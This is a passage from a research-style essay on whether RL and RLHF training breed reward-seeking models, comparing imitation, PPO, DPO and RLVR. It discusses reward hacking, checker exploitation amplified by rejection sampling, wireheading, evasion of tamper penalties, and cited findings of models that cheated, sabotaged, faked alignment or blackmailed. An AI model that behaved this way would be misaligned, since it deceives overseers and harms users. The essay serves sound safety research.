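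Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The same happens in the toy example, where dividing the same computation among 101 tasks slows everything equally, so reward-seeking keeps its elevenfold advantage.

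The conclusion depends on reward-seeking having an early advantage and carrying over to other tasks at least as well as the alternatives. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't also improve reward-seeking attempts. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Another wanted the model to count reasoning about the grader as a disadvantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training might favor, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

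### Do these results carry over to preference tuning?

In RLHF with PPO, the model makes attempts and something scores them, which is one of the properties that seem to matter. It has the others to a much lesser degree. InstructGPT's prompts covered many subjects, but a single reward model scored all the answers, and being polite, following the requested format and hedging could raise the score on a large share of them. In the toy model's terms, these local habits carried over well, so thinking about the grader had less of an advantage.

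Current RL on agent tasks is more varied. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes runs across about a million environments. Tests, answer checkers and AI judges reward different things, and the environments all share little beyond having some way to grade the result.

RL training has also grown. Beam, a 2026 model from Reflection AI, made more than 100 million attempts during RL, about 400 times as many as InstructGPT. By Lambert's figures, its developers used 6,144 chips for less than four weeks of pretraining and about 10,500 chips for four weeks of RL, so RL took at least 63% of the chip time in those two stages. Lambert says RL now generally uses more computation than pretraining.

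DPO on fixed pairs is even less like the o3 experiment, because the model makes no attempts of its own. Reasoning about raters could still become more common if the preferred answers already contained it, or if it helped the model tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation, and a model trained with RLVR on code may be most sensitive to what earns reward in coding. Researchers could test the first suggestion with the same method by teaching one copy of a chat model that paid raters like long answers and users like short ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. Until someone does this, the o3 result supports a worry about large-scale RL with automated graders much more strongly than it supports the claim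 that RLHF produces reward-seekers. Many models go through both kinds of training, so an "RLHF model" may well be a reward-seeker because of a different training stage.

### One-step training and later effects

A delayed score can reward an answer's later effects even when training has only a single step, as the example of the stuck student showed. This is one weakness in the reassuring argument some people make from the definitions, that the model should be indifferent to what happens after it answers because RLHF on single answers is a contextual bandit.

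Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found another. Their subject is learners that change the data they will later receive, such as a recommendation system that drives some of its users away. They distinguish three things that people often run together:

- An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
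- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

One-step training can hide an incentive from the learner without removing it, and a change elsewhere in the training process can reveal it. In the experiments, adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the learner learns, sometimes revealed the incentive. So did using Q-learning, even when the learner was meant to optimize only immediate reward.

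A company could do the same thing by accident when it chooses between two chatbots. Users rate chatbot A's answers at 8.0 every month. They rate chatbot B's at 7.8 in the first month, but B makes them dependent on it, and they rate it at 8.6 in the next two months. One-step training on the first month's ratings favors A's behavior. But if the company keeps the chatbot with the higher three-month average, it keeps B, which averages 8.3. Each chatbot's training was one-step, but the company's choice rewarded an effect on users over several months.

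A model that doesn't influence its future inputs may have had too little capacity or training to learn how. For this reason, Krueger and colleagues use very simple environments as "unit tests", where they can be confident that a learner will pursue any incentive revealed to it. If developers scored single answers, this stage of training gave no direct credit for later effects. To conclude that the model is indifferent to those effects, we would also need to know how the developers measured the scores and how they chose which model to keep.

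### Is imitation safer than RLHF?

The argument for imitation is that a model trained to copy stays close to text we already know and largely trust. RLHF trains a model to produce whatever scores well, which might be something no person would have written. On this argument, a model trained to imitate should be safer than an equally capable one trained with RLHF.

Commenters on a 2023 LessWrong post by Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 experiment on human preferences, developed this case. One wanted to rely on models that predict ordinary text and steer them by choosing how the document begins. On this view, such a model is safe to the extent that its outputs are things that normally occur in our world, and RLHF removes that assurance by moving the model's probabilities away from those of ordinary text.

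Another commenter compared two models with nearly identical outputs. Developers train the first with RL, using a reward from a probe that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether it is being truthful. They train the second to copy the first model's final outputs. The commenter expected the first model to score as more truthful on the probe, because its training had rewarded any internal activity that satisfied the probe. The second model wasn't trained to satisfy the probe, so the probe should be more trustworthy when applied to it. This helps anyone who relies on reading a model's internal activity, but it doesn't make the outputs safer, because the second model would also copy the first model's deceptive text.

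Christiano replied that predicting web text probably isn't a good way to get things done, so developers won't limit themselves to it without a good reason. He also pointed out that almost all the differences the critics had described, including the narrow answers that janus had blamed on RLHF, came from supervised fine-tuning. He couldn't see what safety property predicting internet text would have that predicting human demonstrators would lack, and said the distinction felt to him like "magical thinking".

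He had two different worries. The first was that an AI system selected for actions that lead to high reward might disempower people to get it. This applies only if the system can increase its reward by gaining power. The second was that a system with some other ambitious goal might choose low-loss actions as a means to that goal, and so survive training. This can arise whenever a system is trained to minimize a loss, including by imitation.

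Whether the argument for imitation works depends on what the model imitates.

| The model learns to copy | Is the source trustworthy? | Has anything selected outputs by score? |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Only partly, since people write harmful text too | Not usually |
| People's demonstrations | As far as the writers are careful | Not usually |
| Another model's answers | Only as far as that model is | Often, in the other model's own training |
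| Its own best-scored answers | Less so with every round | Yes |

The last row is rejection sampling, which can amplify cheating. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker and always passes, while the others pass 20% of the time. If the model fits the accepted answers perfectly, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by five. After five rounds, about 76% of its answers exploit the flaw.

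Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found problems with training a model to copy another model. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT but not RL. Unlike other models, this version expressed negative emotion, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the training answers.

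For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers got rid of the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. Other examples may have carried weaker signs of the same traits, so the model could still learn them after the deletions, while the new answers trained it to behave differently. The argument that "the model only imitated" offers little reassurance if nobody has checked the teacher. The teacher could itself have been trained with RL, in which case its habits would pass to a model that had never received a reward.

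Imitation doesn't always keep a model closer to its starting point either. In the experiments on forgetting, SFT on other people's answers moved models further than on-policy RL did. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter cited Sydney, Microsoft's aggressive early version of Bing's chatbot, as evidence that supervised training on chat transcripts was a poor substitute for RLHF. But the commenter was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, much like the guess that had misled people about text-davinci-002.

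The argument is strongest for SFT on demonstrations that careful people wrote, with no later selection by score. It is also hardest to produce a model that is better than its demonstrators this way, so requiring the two models to be equally capable may rule out most of the comparisons that developers care about.

### Does RLHF solve the problem of specifying an objective?

People can often recognize good behavior that they can't describe in a formula, as the robot that learned backflips showed. RLHF lets them supply judgments instead, so in one sense it solves the problem of specifying an objective. This argument requires the reward to be based on people's judgments, as it is in PPO against a human reward model, DPO on human comparisons and selection by human ratings. It doesn't apply to RLVR, where somebody still has to write the check that determines the reward.

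Karpathy made the opposite argument, that what looks good to people is only a proxy for good work, and long training will teach the model to exploit the difference. This argument applies only when training combines human judgments with strong optimization on the model's own outputs. Long PPO runs and many rounds of rejection sampling involve such optimization, but a single pass of DPO on fixed pairs does not.

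Both arguments can be sound, because "solve" means something different in each. The first is about whether people can express what they want, and the second is about what happens when a capable system optimizes for what they expressed. In his 2023 post, Christiano argued that much of the earlier alignment research had addressed parts of the problem that RLHF already solves, but not the important ways RLHF fails.

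Critics sometimes compare RLHF to a setup in which a person watches a machine and presses a reward button whenever it does well. A capable enough machine might get more presses by deceiving the person or seizing the button than by doing good work. People disagree about whether RLHF differs from this setup in principle or only has more parts between the person and the machine.

In TAMER, a trainer scored the agent as it played, which is close to a literal reward button. Each InstructGPT episode ended after a single answer, so during training the model had no chance to act on the labelers or on the computer that held the reward model. A defender of RLHF can reasonably say that a policy-gradient method reinforces only what the model does, and that InstructGPT never took control of its reward. A critic can reply that a single answer can deceive a labeler, and that an agent with tools and a long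 task may be able to take control of its reward.

A commenter on *Physics of RL* described two failures that the comparison tends to merge. Suppose a user who wants to be healthier builds an agent whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. In *wireheading*, the agent takes control of its own reward signal and sets it as high as possible. In *specification gaming*, it leaves the signal alone but forces the user to exercise endlessly. Human judgment helps with specification gaming, because a judge who sees the agent threatening the user can give it a low score even though the step count is excellent. It doesn't help with wireheading if the agent can change the score afterward.

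Training against such tampering may not be enough. In a thought experiment from the 2023 discussion, Alice trains an agent in an environment that contains the source of its reward, and the agent learns to hack the source. She then penalizes the agent whenever a simple search finds that it could easily gain access to the source, and the hacking stops. Bob objects that a more capable agent could learn many innocent-looking facts about its environment without triggering the penalty, and combine them later.

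The critics seem right in principle about narrow RLHF. Its reward depends on how people respond, or on a prediction of how they would respond, and a model can get a good response without doing good work. The defenders are right that we can't infer from this what a particular model learned, which depends on what it could do during training and what the judges could see.

In a 2025 Anthropic paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on real programming environments that Anthropic used for RL. The models learned to cheat and then also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned. RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts made them behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better.

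Højmark and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit this pattern, which is that safety training may teach a reward-seeker what graders want in a particular setting without changing what it pursues. The same pattern could also appear if the safety training simply failed to generalize, since it contained no agent tasks. Under either explanation, the claim that "RLHF fixed the problem" could be true of the chatbot but false of the same model with access to a computer.

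The content of the reward also matters. In 2026, OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as acknowledging uncertainty and staying open to correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated the main results with GRPO on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After only 51,200 attempts, the model did better on tests of these traits in new areas and on general alignment tests, and was harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to adopt a bad character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. Still, RL made one model cheat and another more trustworthy, so the label "RL" can't explain either result.

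### Six facts to state with a claim

Each of these arguments becomes easier to check if the person making it says six things about the training: who wrote the data, where the reward came from, how far ahead it reached and how training divided the credit, what kept the model near its starting point, how much training there was, and at which stage it took place. The table does this for one claim from each argument:

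- **Reward-seeking:** more RL made o3 more likely to side with its grader.
- **Imitation:** the SFT step gave InstructGPT no grader to exploit.
- **Objective:** the PPO step taught InstructGPT to give answers that labelers would prefer.

| Fact | Reward-seeking (o3) | Imitation (InstructGPT's SFT) | Objective (InstructGPT's PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | The model's own attempts | Labelers' answers to 12,725 prompts | The model's own answers to 31,144 prompts |
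| Reward source | Automated graders, details undisclosed | None | Reward model trained on labelers' rankings |
| Horizon and credit | Undisclosed | Each token matched to the demonstration | One answer, with separate credit for each token |
| Regularization | Undisclosed | No KL penalty | Weak KL penalty, plus pretraining text |
| Amount of training | Undisclosed | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 60 petaflop/s-days |
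| Stage | After pretraining, without safety training | First step after pretraining | After SFT |

The restated claims are narrower. The first is about a model that learned from its own attempts in a run without safety training, and it may not hold for a model with a strong KL penalty or a short RL stage. The second stops being true of InstructGPT once PPO begins, and it doesn't rule out bad habits copied from the labelers. The third is about single answers to customers' prompts, judged by about 40 contractors, and is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for hours.

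One objection is that developers seldom publish these facts. OpenAI's 2022 paper supplies all six for InstructGPT, but half of the o3 column is blank. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 had similar gaps, and Samyani and Jozdien had to build their own environments and data because OpenAI hadn't released the details of its own. Recipes with many stages require even more disclosure, because all six facts are needed for each stage and for each teacher in a distillation.

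This limits what outsiders can conclude, but a label doesn't supply the missing facts. Someone who writes "reward source unknown" at least won't apply a finding about reward models to a system that may never have had one.

Behavioral tests can make up for some of the missing information, because they measure what the training produced. But the test that Højmark and colleagues used requires fine-tuning dozens of copies of the model, taken from several points in its training. Apollo Research could do this for o3 because it was working with OpenAI. Outsiders can do it only for models such as Olmo 3, whose developers have released intermediate versions.
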